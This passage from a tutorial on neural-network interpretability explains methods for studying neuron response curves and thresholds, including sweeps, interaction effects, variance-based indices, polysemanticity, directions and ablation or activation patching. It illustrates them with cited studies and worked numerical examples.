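Straight edges with the right orientation also produced a weak response, so the neurons might respond to anything with that orientation. To check, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated a neuron when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc, which is good evidence that the neurons respond to curvature as well as orientation.

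In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. A coarse sweep would miss these jumps, and a smooth line through its points would make the neuron look steadier than it is.

For one curve detector, the researchers also examined the pre-activation. It averaged about −200 across the photographs and was above zero for only 11% of them. Images with values near zero tended to contain straight lines or no arcs, while the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The activation is zero for all of these images, so it doesn't distinguish a missing curve from one that points the wrong way.

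Some neurons in the brain show both sides of such a response directly. More recent recordings from macaque visual cortex, combined with networks trained to predict the neurons' responses, revealed many neurons that fire at a moderate rate when the animal sees a plain grey screen. One kind of image raises the rate and another lowers it. To measure the width of such a response, we would have to use the grey-screen rate as the baseline instead of zero.

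### One peak or several

A response curve with several peaks may still have a simple explanation. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 responded to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The researchers concluded that it was better to think of the neuron as detecting a tilted circle. Many neurons in the layers before the ten curve detectors had a weaker second peak 180 degrees from the main one.

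*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compares the number of peaks in the response curves of artificial and biological neurons. The biological data came from published recordings of monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. The artificial neurons were in the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to classify photographs.

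Tripp showed the networks a bent wire, a scooter and a human head from different angles, and plotted the responses of ten strongly responding neurons from each layer. In the monkey recordings, most neurons responded to the wire with a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, and a minority also responded to the view from the opposite side. Most of the network neurons had broad curves with several peaks. The scooter, which belonged to one of the trained categories, gave much the same result as the wire, which suggests that the difference from the monkey recordings didn't arise just because the wire was unlike anything in the training photographs.

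One layer of AlexNet did contain several narrow, bell-shaped responses to the wire, each with two peaks. Tripp suggests that the second peak may come from training the network on mirror images. If so, it would be weak evidence of what the neuron is for.

Other features gave a closer match. For object size, Tripp measured the width of the response curve in octaves, or doublings in size, between the two sizes at which the response falls to half its peak. The most common width was about 1.5 octaves in the monkey neurons and about 1 in AlexNet. Many network neurons also had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak for an object's horizontal position. A neuron can therefore have a simple curve for one feature and a complicated one for another.

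The comparison covers only two networks, and Tripp could not exactly reproduce the images shown to the monkeys. The biological neurons' responses also changed over time, whereas each network gave one response per image. The comparison supports only the modest conclusion that we shouldn't assume an artificial neuron has a single peak just because textbook examples from the brain do. A sweep that stops at the first peak may miss others.

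### What the strongest examples leave out

Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, a common shortcut, would tell us very little about thresholds in the lending network. If every applicant has debt payments of 1,000 dollars, neurons A and B both respond most strongly to the applicants with the highest credit scores. Their lists of top applicants would therefore be identical, even though A switches on at a score of 550 and B at 700.

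In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how much people learn about a neuron from images that strongly activate it. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Alongside the copies, some participants saw nine images that strongly activated the same neuron, either photographs or synthetic images adjusted by computer to maximise the activation. Others saw no examples.

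Random guessing would score 50%. Participants who saw no examples scored about 60%, and those who saw photographs or synthetic images scored about 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants, so a lack of effort or expertise probably doesn't explain the low scores.

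Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a function usually can't be described fully by its highest points. In their experiment, strongly activating examples gave people only limited help in predicting the effect of a change to the input. The experiment doesn't show that response curves would have helped more, because no participant saw one. The squares used to cover parts of the image also had a fixed size and shape, so they often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered.

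A different problem is that the strongest examples account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50, another image classifier, to zero. They measured how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of error, on each image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up each group's share of the total effect:

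| Images included, strongest first | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

The 15 strongest images had almost nine times the effect we would expect if every image counted equally, but this was still only about a quarter of one percent of the total. An explanation based on them could be accurate for those images and still miss nearly everything else the neuron does.

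Images that activate a neuron weakly can also show a different subject from those that activate it strongly. One ResNet-50 neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations the images mostly showed dogs and similar animals. Methods that looked only at the top images missed the dogs. For a neuron that responded to birds, the kind of bird changed with the level of activation.

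Oikarinen and Weng try to cover the full range of activations by describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski. To test a description, they use it to predict the neuron's activation on new images. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect preservation, their method scored 0.07 and the best earlier method 0.02. Covering the whole range clearly helps, but these descriptions still leave out most of what the network uses.

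A sweep covers the full range of one feature, but the resulting activations may fall within a small part of the neuron's range. If a sweep never brings the snow neuron above a low activation, we learn nothing about its response to snow. Comparing the activations in a sweep with those the neuron produces on ordinary data can reveal this problem.

### Bands of activation

The snow neuron suggests that we can also explain a neuron by dividing its activations into bands, such as 0.8 to 1.0, and looking for a meaning in each. Many different inputs may produce activations in the same band. The bands on a response curve, by contrast, are ranges of input values, such as credit scores from 600 to 750.

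Dawson and Medler's mushroom bands were of this kind. Their density plots showed each training example as a dot at the neuron's activation for that example, with a random vertical shift so that the dots didn't cover one another. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000) describes this method and an alternative, which is to count the examples in a histogram. Either can show the pre-activation instead of the activation.

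In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network to recognise a logic problem's type and whether its argument was valid. The dots for its hidden neurons fell into bands with gaps between them. The researchers could describe almost every band by features that its problems shared, and these descriptions were important in explaining how the network classified the problems.

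The hidden neurons were "value units", which have a Gaussian activation function instead of a sigmoid. Berkeley says the method was designed for this kind of neuron. A simple Gaussian is a = e^(−z²), which is 1 when z is 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. A value unit can therefore switch on and off again in a single sweep, even in the first layer, where a sigmoid or ReLU neuron can switch only once.

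Features that are either present or absent also help to produce bands. Suppose that a value unit receives two such features, each 0 or 1, and computes z = x₁ + x₂ − 1:

| Features present | Pre-activation z | Activation e^(−z²) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0.37 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1 | 0.37 |

The dots can fall only at 0.37 and 1.00, however many examples we run. A dot at 1.00 means exactly one feature is present. The band at 0.37 contains two opposite cases, which a plot of the pre-activation would separate. If the features could take any value between 0 and 1, the activations would spread out and the gaps might disappear. A network that processes photographs or credit scores therefore may not show clear bands, even if one trained on logic problems does.

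Researchers disagreed about how much a band explains. Berkeley took the readable bands as a sign that the parts of such networks differ less from symbols, the discrete units of logic and language, than many people had assumed. Piercey and Dawson, in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, call this kind of conclusion premature, because a band can have a clear meaning and still not determine the network's answer by itself. In coarse coding, the answer depends on a combination of neurons that each narrow down the possibilities. The mushroom network combined two neurons in this way to recognise some of its edible mushrooms.

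### Activation ranges in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They recorded neurons' activations while models processed texts labelled by subject, such as business or sport. For each subject, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the neurons most strongly associated with a subject, the distributions for different subjects often overlapped little, even when a neuron responded to several subjects.

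They assign each subject a range around its average activation μ:

range = μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations for that subject. If activations for business articles average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range runs from 1 to 3. Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by setting activations to zero only when they fell inside the range for a chosen subject, and compared this with setting the same neurons to zero for every text. A good intervention would stop the model from recognising the chosen subject without affecting its ability to recognise the others.

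In GPT-2, they applied this to half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on the chosen news subject fell by about 85 percentage points with ranges and 87 with whole neurons, while accuracy on the other subjects fell by 6 points with ranges and 16 with whole neurons. In a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the other subjects fell much more, by 48 points with ranges and 66 with whole neurons, although they intervened on only 30% of the neurons.

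Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test. An intervention limited to a range leaves activations outside it unchanged, so we expect it to do less damage than removing the neuron for every text. The large losses in Llama also suggest that the ranges for different subjects overlap considerably in that model. Each range is five standard deviations wide, which is enough to include many activations from other subjects.

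*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the categories a neuron responds to overlap across its activation range instead of occupying separate segments, although the segments become more uniform as activation rises. Haider and colleagues also found more overlap in neurons less strongly associated with a subject, and in the early layers of GPT-2. Separate ranges therefore seem common among neurons selected for their strong response to a subject, but a neuron selected because it switches near a network's threshold may not have them.

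## When varying one feature at a time misleads

A sweep shows how a neuron responds along a single line through the possible inputs. Experimenters make mistakes when they apply the result to inputs off that line. The neuron may respond to the swept feature only in combination with another, or switch on for inputs that none of the sweeps include. Some inputs on the line may represent cases that never occur. The neuron may also respond to several unrelated features, only one of which the experimenter varied.

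### When one feature's effect depends on another

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) says that two inputs interact when changing them together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

Take a ReLU neuron that adds two features, each running from 0 to 1:

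h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

If we sweep x₁ with x₂ at 0, the pre-activation rises from −1.5 to −0.5 and the activation stays at zero, so x₁ seems to have no effect. With x₂ at 1, the neuron switches on when x₁ reaches 0.5. The threshold is 1.5 − x₂, which lies below 1 only when x₂ is above 0.5. The interaction shows up in the activations at the four extremes:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
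| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising either feature alone from 0 does not change the activation, but raising both adds 0.5. The features don't interact in the pre-activation, where each adds 1 regardless of the other's value. The ReLU creates the interaction by setting negative values to 0. Here too, recording the pre-activation reveals an effect that doesn't appear in the activation.

Recording the pre-activation doesn't help with every interaction. Suppose that the pre-activation of a deeper neuron is close to a product:

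z = (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

Varying one feature at a time can mislead when a neuron switches on only if z = (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) is positive, which happens when both features are above 0.5 or both are below it. With x₂ at 1, z rises from −0.25 to 0.25 as x₁ increases from 0 to 1, and the neuron switches on as x₁ passes 0.5. With x₂ at 0, z falls from 0.25 to −0.25, and the neuron switches off at the same point. If x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rising and falling curves cancel, so the average of z is zero for every value of x₁. A sweep of x₁ with x₂ held at 0.5 is also flat. Either result would suggest that x₁ doesn't matter, although x₁ determines whether the neuron is on at every value of x₂ except 0.5.

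Averaging the activation instead of the pre-activation produces a different mistake. After a ReLU, the average is |x₁ − 0.5|/8, a V with its lowest point at 0.5. The neuron looks as if it responds to both low and high values of x₁, but from any single baseline it responds to only one or the other.

Plotting the pre-activation curves separately and colouring them by x₂ would reveal the interaction, because they rise when x₂ is above 0.5 and fall when it is below.

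### How much of the input space the sweeps miss

A one-at-a-time design sweeps each feature in turn from a single central baseline. Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against using this design with many features.

Let k features each run from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0.5 for all of them. The possible inputs form a square for two features, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. A sweep changes one feature by at most 0.5, so every input in every sweep lies within 0.5 of the centre. All the sweeps therefore fit inside a ball that just touches the faces of the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

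π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share shrinks quickly as we add features:

| Number of features | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |

The rest of the cube lies towards its corners, where several features are far from their central values at once. Even these figures overstate how much of the cube the method covers. As Saltelli and colleagues note when they retell the argument, the sweeps trace only a "hypercross" within the ball, a set of lines that meet at its centre.

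A neuron can easily be active on inputs that the sweeps miss. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds ten features, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 6. At the central baseline, where every feature is 0.5, the features sum to 5. Raising any one of them to 1 brings the sum only to 5.5, so all ten activation curves are flat at zero. Yet if the features vary independently and uniformly, the neuron is active for about 14% of inputs.

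The volume of the ball doesn't measure how often a sweep will mislead, though. If a neuron's pre-activation is x₁ − 0.7, the other nine features have no effect, and a single sweep of x₁ describes the neuron completely while covering almost none of the cube. The figures show how much an experimenter has to assume about the untested inputs, but those assumptions may be correct. The figures also weight every part of the cube equally, whereas real data may leave large parts of it empty.

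Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep using one-at-a-time designs. Modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to move far from it, and changing many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash. Changing one input also makes the result easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from that input. This advantage matters for studying neurons, and we can keep it by repeating the sweeps from many baselines. Saltelli and colleagues accept some methods of this kind as global, meaning that they explore the whole input space, because they measure one factor's effect at many points.

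An experimenter can check for missed regions by recording the neuron on a few thousand ordinary inputs. If it is often on for these inputs but never during the sweeps, the sweeps have missed regions where it turns on. Some of the inputs that turned it on can then serve as new baselines. Sweeping from 50 baselines takes 50 times as many runs as sweeping from one.

### Inputs that could not exist

Features in real data often change together. Older applicants, for example, tend to have more work experience. If we take a 50-year-old with 25 years of experience and sweep the age down to 20 while holding experience fixed, we get a 20-year-old with 25 years of experience, which is impossible. The network still produces an output, but its training data contained no such people, so that output may be arbitrary.

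Suppose that a ReLU neuron has the pre-activation

z = years worked − age + 10

and that every applicant started work at 16 or later. Years worked can then be at most age − 16, so z is never above −6 and the neuron is off for every possible applicant. The sweep from the 50-year-old nevertheless finds a clean threshold. The neuron switches on when age falls below 35, although an applicant with 25 years of experience must be at least 41. The threshold is a correct description of the formula but explains nothing about the network's decisions on real applicants.

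We could avoid such inputs by comparing real applicants who differ in age but have nearly the same values for the other features. For the 50-year-old, we could collect applicants with 24 to 26 years of experience and plot the neuron's activation against their age. The youngest would be 40, and the neuron would be off for all of the applicants. This may work well with only a few features, but with many there may be no close matches. If we widen the search, we include people who differ in other ways too, and those differences may cause some of the variation in the plot.

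Accumulated local effects, a method for estimating the average effect of a feature, relies on real cases in a different way. To apply it to a neuron, we would:

1. Divide the ages into short intervals, such as 30 to 35.
2. For each real applicant in an interval, run the network twice, once with age set to the lower end and once with age set to the upper end. Leave the other features unchanged.
3. Subtract the neuron's activation at the lower end from its activation at the upper end, and average these differences within the interval.
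4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval to the oldest to obtain a curve.

Each applicant's age changes by only a few years, so the inputs stay close to real ones. The method also separates the effect of age from that of years worked better than a plain plot of activation against age. If a neuron depends only on years worked, the plain plot would still rise with age, because older applicants have worked longer. The accumulated curve would be flat, because changing age alone doesn't change the neuron's activation.

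With five-year intervals, the neuron that compares years worked with age stays off in every run, but ten-year intervals could produce impossible applicants again. For example, the method could turn a 39-year-old with 23 years of experience into a 30-year-old with the same experience, and the pre-activation would be 3. However, narrower intervals contain fewer real cases, so their averages are less reliable.

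The method needs only two runs per applicant, but its result is still an average. For the product neuron's pre-activation, the local differences are positive when x₂ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. If x₂ is spread evenly, these differences cancel, and the accumulated curve is as flat as the ordinary average. We still need to look for interactions even when the method avoids impossible inputs.

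A scatter plot of the swept feature against each of the others is a good first check on whether the sweep produces combinations of values that don't occur in the real data. If it does, the experimenter can limit the response curve to the part of the sweep that stays within the data. This takes no extra work but misses any threshold outside the data. That is acceptable for explaining decisions on ordinary inputs, but those thresholds may matter most for predicting what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions.

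### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cars and cats. A sweep that made a drawing gradually more like a cat could produce a clean curve with a clear threshold. It would still be wrong to call the neuron a cat detector, or to conclude from its activity that an image contains a cat, because cars activate it too.

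A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by having them share neurons. Two neurons, for example, could represent three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each between 0 and 1:

- Neuron 1: a₁ = f₁ + 0.7f₃
- Neuron 2: a₂ = f₂ + 0.7f₃

If we sweep f₁ while the other features are at 0, neuron 1 rises and neuron 2 stays at zero, which doesn't reveal that neuron 1 also responds to f₃. When neuron 1's activation is 0.7, f₁ could be 0.7 or f₃ could be 1. To tell these cases apart, we need to look at both neurons, for example by calculating 0.7a₁ + 0.7a₂. This sum is 0.98 when f₃ is 1 and the others are 0, and at most 0.7 when only f₁ or only f₂ is present. A cutoff of 0.8 therefore picks out f₃ unless f₁ and f₂ occur together, so the code works well only if they rarely do.

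The weights 0.7 and 0.7 define a direction in activation space. We can sweep an input feature and plot the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, just as we would plot the activation of a single neuron.

Testing a neuron on a narrow set of inputs, or looking only at its highest activations, can hide its other meanings. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) uses logical formulas such as "car or cat" to explain a broader range of activations. A practical test is to look for ordinary inputs that strongly activate the neuron but lack the feature being varied. Finding none in one dataset doesn't rule out other meanings, because the neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset.

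### The case for studying directions instead

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* that single neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, the image classifier that Tripp compared with monkey neurons. They call an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, and interpretable if people can understand it. They compared neurons with principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another. The first captures as much of the variation in a layer's activations as a single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

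In one of AlexNet's later layers, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance. Accounting for as much with individual neurons took the 2,782 with the highest variance, because many neurons vary together. If two neurons always had the same activation, each would account for half of their combined variance, while a single direction would account for all of it.

By definition, the first 42 principal components explain at least as much variance as any 42 neurons, so only the size of the gap is informative. An activation can also vary a lot without affecting the network's answer, so Dey and colleagues tested importance by removing components and neurons cumulatively, starting with those of highest variance, and measuring the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more. This is better evidence that the components matter, although removing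 a component also removes more of the layer's variation than removing a neuron does, so some extra loss of accuracy is expected.

In a test of interpretability, 22 participants saw rows of images showing how the input changes along a component or neuron. Each row appeared next to a shuffled copy, and participants had to choose the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in one early layer and two late ones. This task is closer to reading a response curve than the usual task of recognising what strongly activating images have in common, because participants judge a gradual change. However, the comparison covers only one old network, and participants could recognise a coherent series without understanding what is changing.

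Principal components don't always line up with the features an experimenter cares about either. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built a layer of 28 artificial edge detectors that differed only in the frequency, angle and phase of their preferred stripes. Principal components recovered the frequency and phase but not the angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require the directions to be at right angles, recovered all three. Two other methods, including non-negative matrix factorisation, recovered none. The researchers judged the results by eye and warned that they were more likely to notice the changes they expected.

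In a larger study, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants to test directions derived from the activations of particular neurons. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine contrasting images. Participants then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would score 50%.

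For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the whole layer's responses to those images as sums of ten directions, and selected the direction that was most often the strongest. In their first experiment, participants could sometimes succeed just by noticing that the two sets showed different kinds of object, such as monkeys and non-monkeys. Later experiments reduced this problem by drawing the contrasting images from the same or related categories:

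| Network | Correct with directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Colin and colleagues also checked that the directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the matching neurons did. Directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, whereas neurons showed no significant trend. The results support using directions, especially late in a network, but participants recognised the pattern for most neurons too. The researchers admit that their control for object categories only partly succeeded. They tested only strongly activating images, so we can't tell from the scores whether directions have clearer thresholds.

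Klindt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without new participants. They scored each neuron in a layer of ResNet50 by the similarity of its five most strongly activating images, as measured by another network. They also grouped images with similar activations and used the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than neurons, principal components and several alternatives. Grouping similar activations is likely to bring similar-looking images together, so we would expect this method to score well.

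Neurons have an advantage over directions in explaining thresholds because the network applies its activation function to neurons, so only they have a built-in switching point. If the curve for a direction in a ReLU layer has a corner at a credit score of 550, a neuron in that layer or an earlier one must have switched there. Directions can show what a layer represents, but to explain where its response changes, we usually have to look at the neurons.

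### Varying several features together

The most direct way to study an interaction between two features is to run every combination of their values in a grid. For the neuron that adds x₁ and x₂ and subtracts 1.5, a grid with steps of 0.1 takes 121 runs. The neuron is on for 15 of them, in a triangle at one corner. The triangle's inner edge is diagonal because the threshold for x₁ falls as x₂ rises. If the threshold didn't depend on x₂, the edge would run parallel to the x₂ axis. For the product neuron, the grid would show two active squares at opposite corners. Studies of arithmetic in language models use similar grids, with one number on each axis.

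Grids require many more runs as the number of features grows. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a grid for each pair still holds the other eight at a baseline. A factorial design varies all the features together but tests only a few values of each. With two values per feature, ten features require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. Comparing these runs reveals interactions between any number of features, as comparing the four extremes did for x₁ and x₂. A fractional design uses a chosen subset of the runs, but some interactions can then no longer be separated from other effects.

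Testing only two values per feature can't locate a threshold and can miss a band. With debt payments at 1,000 dollars, a design that used credit scores of 500 and 850 would miss neuron C's band between 600 and 750. Testing more values would help, but going from two to three per feature would raise the number of runs for ten features from 1,024 to 59,049.

Variance-based indices measure how much of the variation in a neuron's activation comes from each feature. The experimenter draws random values for all the features and runs the network many times. Two indices are particularly useful, where V is the variance and E is the average:

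- First-order index: S₁ = V(E[h | x₁]) / V(h)
- Total index: T₁ = E[V(h | all features except x₁)] / V(h)

For the first-order index, we average the activation at each value of x₁, measure how much this average varies and divide by the total variance. It is the share that x₁ explains by itself. For the total index, we hold every other feature fixed, measure how much the activation varies with x₁, and average over the values of the others. It includes every interaction that involves x₁. With both features spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, the two examples give:

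| Response | First-order index of x₁ | Total index of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

For x₁, the product's first-order index is zero because its average curve is flat, but its total index is one because all of its variation depends on x₁. In the ReLU neuron, each feature alone explains about a quarter of the variance, and their interaction explains about half. A large gap between a feature's first-order and total indices is a reason to look for an interaction.

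The indices don't show where a neuron switches. The standard calculation also assumes that the features vary independently. Ratto and Saltelli make this assumption in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality* when they divide the variance between single features and combinations. Drawing correlated features independently creates the same impossible applicants as a careless sweep, and grids and factorial designs can create them too.

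The table below compares the number of runs each method needs for ten features, with 36 values in each sweep. The last row is based on a common sampling scheme that takes 1,000 × (10 + 2) runs.

| Method | Runs | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sweep per feature | 360 | Locating thresholds from one baseline | Misses interactions |
| A grid for every pair | 58,320 | Seeing how one feature moves another's threshold | Other features stay at the baseline |
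| Two-value factorial design | 1,024 | Detecting interactions between any number of features | Doesn't locate thresholds |
| Variance-based indices | 12,000 | Ranking features and detecting interactions | Doesn't locate thresholds |

A sensible order is to use the indices or a factorial design to find features that interact, draw grids for those pairs, and then locate the thresholds with sweeps. A small network can easily be run as many times as this requires. In a large language model, every run processes a whole prompt, so the experimenter may have enough compute for only a few grids.

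### When a single-feature sweep is enough

Saltelli and colleagues criticize one-at-a-time designs except when the model is known to be linear. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation is linear in the input features, and so is a deeper ReLU neuron's as long as no earlier neuron switches on or off. In both cases, we can predict the effect of changing several features together by adding their separate effects.

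A sweep can also be enough when the question concerns a single case. If a lender wants to know what credit score would have changed the decision for one applicant, that applicant is the right baseline, and interactions with other features don't affect the result. The result is useful only if the applicant could realistically have had the new score with everything else the same, and it doesn't extend to other applicants.

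To make a claim about a whole population, the experimenter needs sweeps from a varied set of real cases. If the thresholds agree closely and the curves stay within realistic inputs, a single number is a fair summary. If the thresholds differ but follow a simple rule, such as rising by 50 points for every 1,000 dollars of debt payments, the experimenter should report the rule instead.

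## How to test whether a neuron produces the network's threshold

A neuron can have a clear threshold and still not contribute to the change in the network's answer, as with neuron B in the invented lending network. To find out whether a neuron contributes, we have to change its activation and check whether the network's threshold moves.

### Transistors tuned to brightness

Jonas and Kording (2017) gave a well-known demonstration of this gap in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely, and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They then studied its 3,510 transistors with standard neuroscience methods. For each transistor, they plotted how often it switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel.

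A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. Jonas and Kording show tuning curves for five of them. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly related to the pixel's brightness, and they think the curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

Jonas and Kording didn't get these curves from sweeps, however. Brightness is an output of the processor, and they recorded it while everything else in the game was also changing. Holding the rest fixed would have removed the influence of the game's stage, so their result is mainly evidence against relying on curves drawn from ordinary activity. Even a well-controlled sweep has part of this problem, because a unit that only receives the result of a calculation can have the same curve as a unit that performs it.

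Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and the games happen to rely on different ones. It would therefore be a mistake to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor".

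Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Studies of thresholds are closer to that case, because they try to explain how one answer changes as one feature changes. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The same caution applies to artificial networks, whose neurons have many more inputs than a transistor and get their weights from training.

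### Removing a neuron

Ablation means removing a neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden ReLU neurons, P and Q. It gives one answer when y is negative and another when y is positive:

P = ReLU(x − 0.3)

Q = ReLU(x − 0.6)

y = P + 2Q − 0.5

P switches on at 0.3 and Q at 0.6. Above 0.6, y = 3x − 2, so the answer changes at x = 0.667, which is neither neuron's threshold. To test P:

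1. Run the sweep normally and locate the network's threshold.
2. Run it again with P's activation fixed at zero, and let the network compute everything after P from the changed value.
3. Locate the threshold again and compare.
4. Do the same with some randomly chosen neurons, to see how far the threshold moves when we remove any neuron at all.

If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, P's average activation is 0.245 and Q's is 0.08. Fixing each neuron at zero or at its average gives these thresholds:

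| Neuron removed | Fixed at zero | Fixed at its average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Without either neuron, the network still has a threshold, but in a different place. The direction it moves depends on the kind of ablation. Fixing Q at zero raises the threshold, and fixing Q at its average lowers it. Q's activation at the original threshold is only 0.067, so fixing it at its average of 0.08 raises the output slightly.

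Ablation to zero can also make a neuron look relevant when it doesn't respond to the feature. Suppose a third neuron always has an activation of 0.1, and the constant in the output is −0.6 instead of −0.5. The network behaves as before. If we set the third neuron to zero, the threshold moves from 0.667 to 0.70, although the neuron only supplied a constant. If we set it to its average, nothing changes. A shift in the threshold therefore shows that the neuron's activation affects where the answer changes for this baseline. To show that the neuron passes on information about x, we also need its response curve or an ablation to the average.

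Both kinds of ablation can give later layers inputs they never receive in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, points out that zero ablation does this by construction. An average is usually a more ordinary value, but it can still be wrong for a particular input. At x = 0.9, for example, replacing P with its average changes it from 0.6 to 0.245 while Q stays at 0.3, a combination that never normally occurs.

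### Copying an activation from another input

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with the one it had on a different input. Its main advantage over ablation is that it uses a value the neuron really produces. The experimenter chooses two inputs with different answers, records the neuron on one, inserts the recorded activation while the network processes the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

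Activations can be copied in either direction between a clean input, on which the behaviour of interest occurs, and a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from clean to corrupted (denoising) shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean (noising) shows which are necessary to maintain it.

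In the network with P and Q, y is −0.3 at x = 0.5, 0.1 at x = 0.7 and 0.7 at x = 0.9. Patching one neuron at a time gives:

| Copy from | Into | y after patching P | y after patching Q | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes, with either neuron |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Yes, with either neuron |

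With inputs of 0.5 and 0.9, either neuron alone is sufficient for a positive answer, so neither is necessary. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.7, both are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone. At 0.9 the output is well above zero and stays positive without one neuron's increase, while at 0.7 it needs both increases. Whether a neuron is necessary or sufficient therefore depends on the pair of inputs, and an experimenter studying a threshold should use pairs at several distances from it.

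Recording how far the output moves reduces this dependence on the pair. Between 0.5 and 0.9, y rises by 1.0. Patching P produces 0.4 of that rise and patching Q produces 0.6. These shares add to 1 because y is a simple sum of the two neurons, but in a deeper network they often won't.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes two difficulties with patching: the copied activation may be incompatible with the rest of the new input, and the behaviour may depend on many neurons together. It considers the evidence for a mechanism strong when several tests agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

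### Backup neurons

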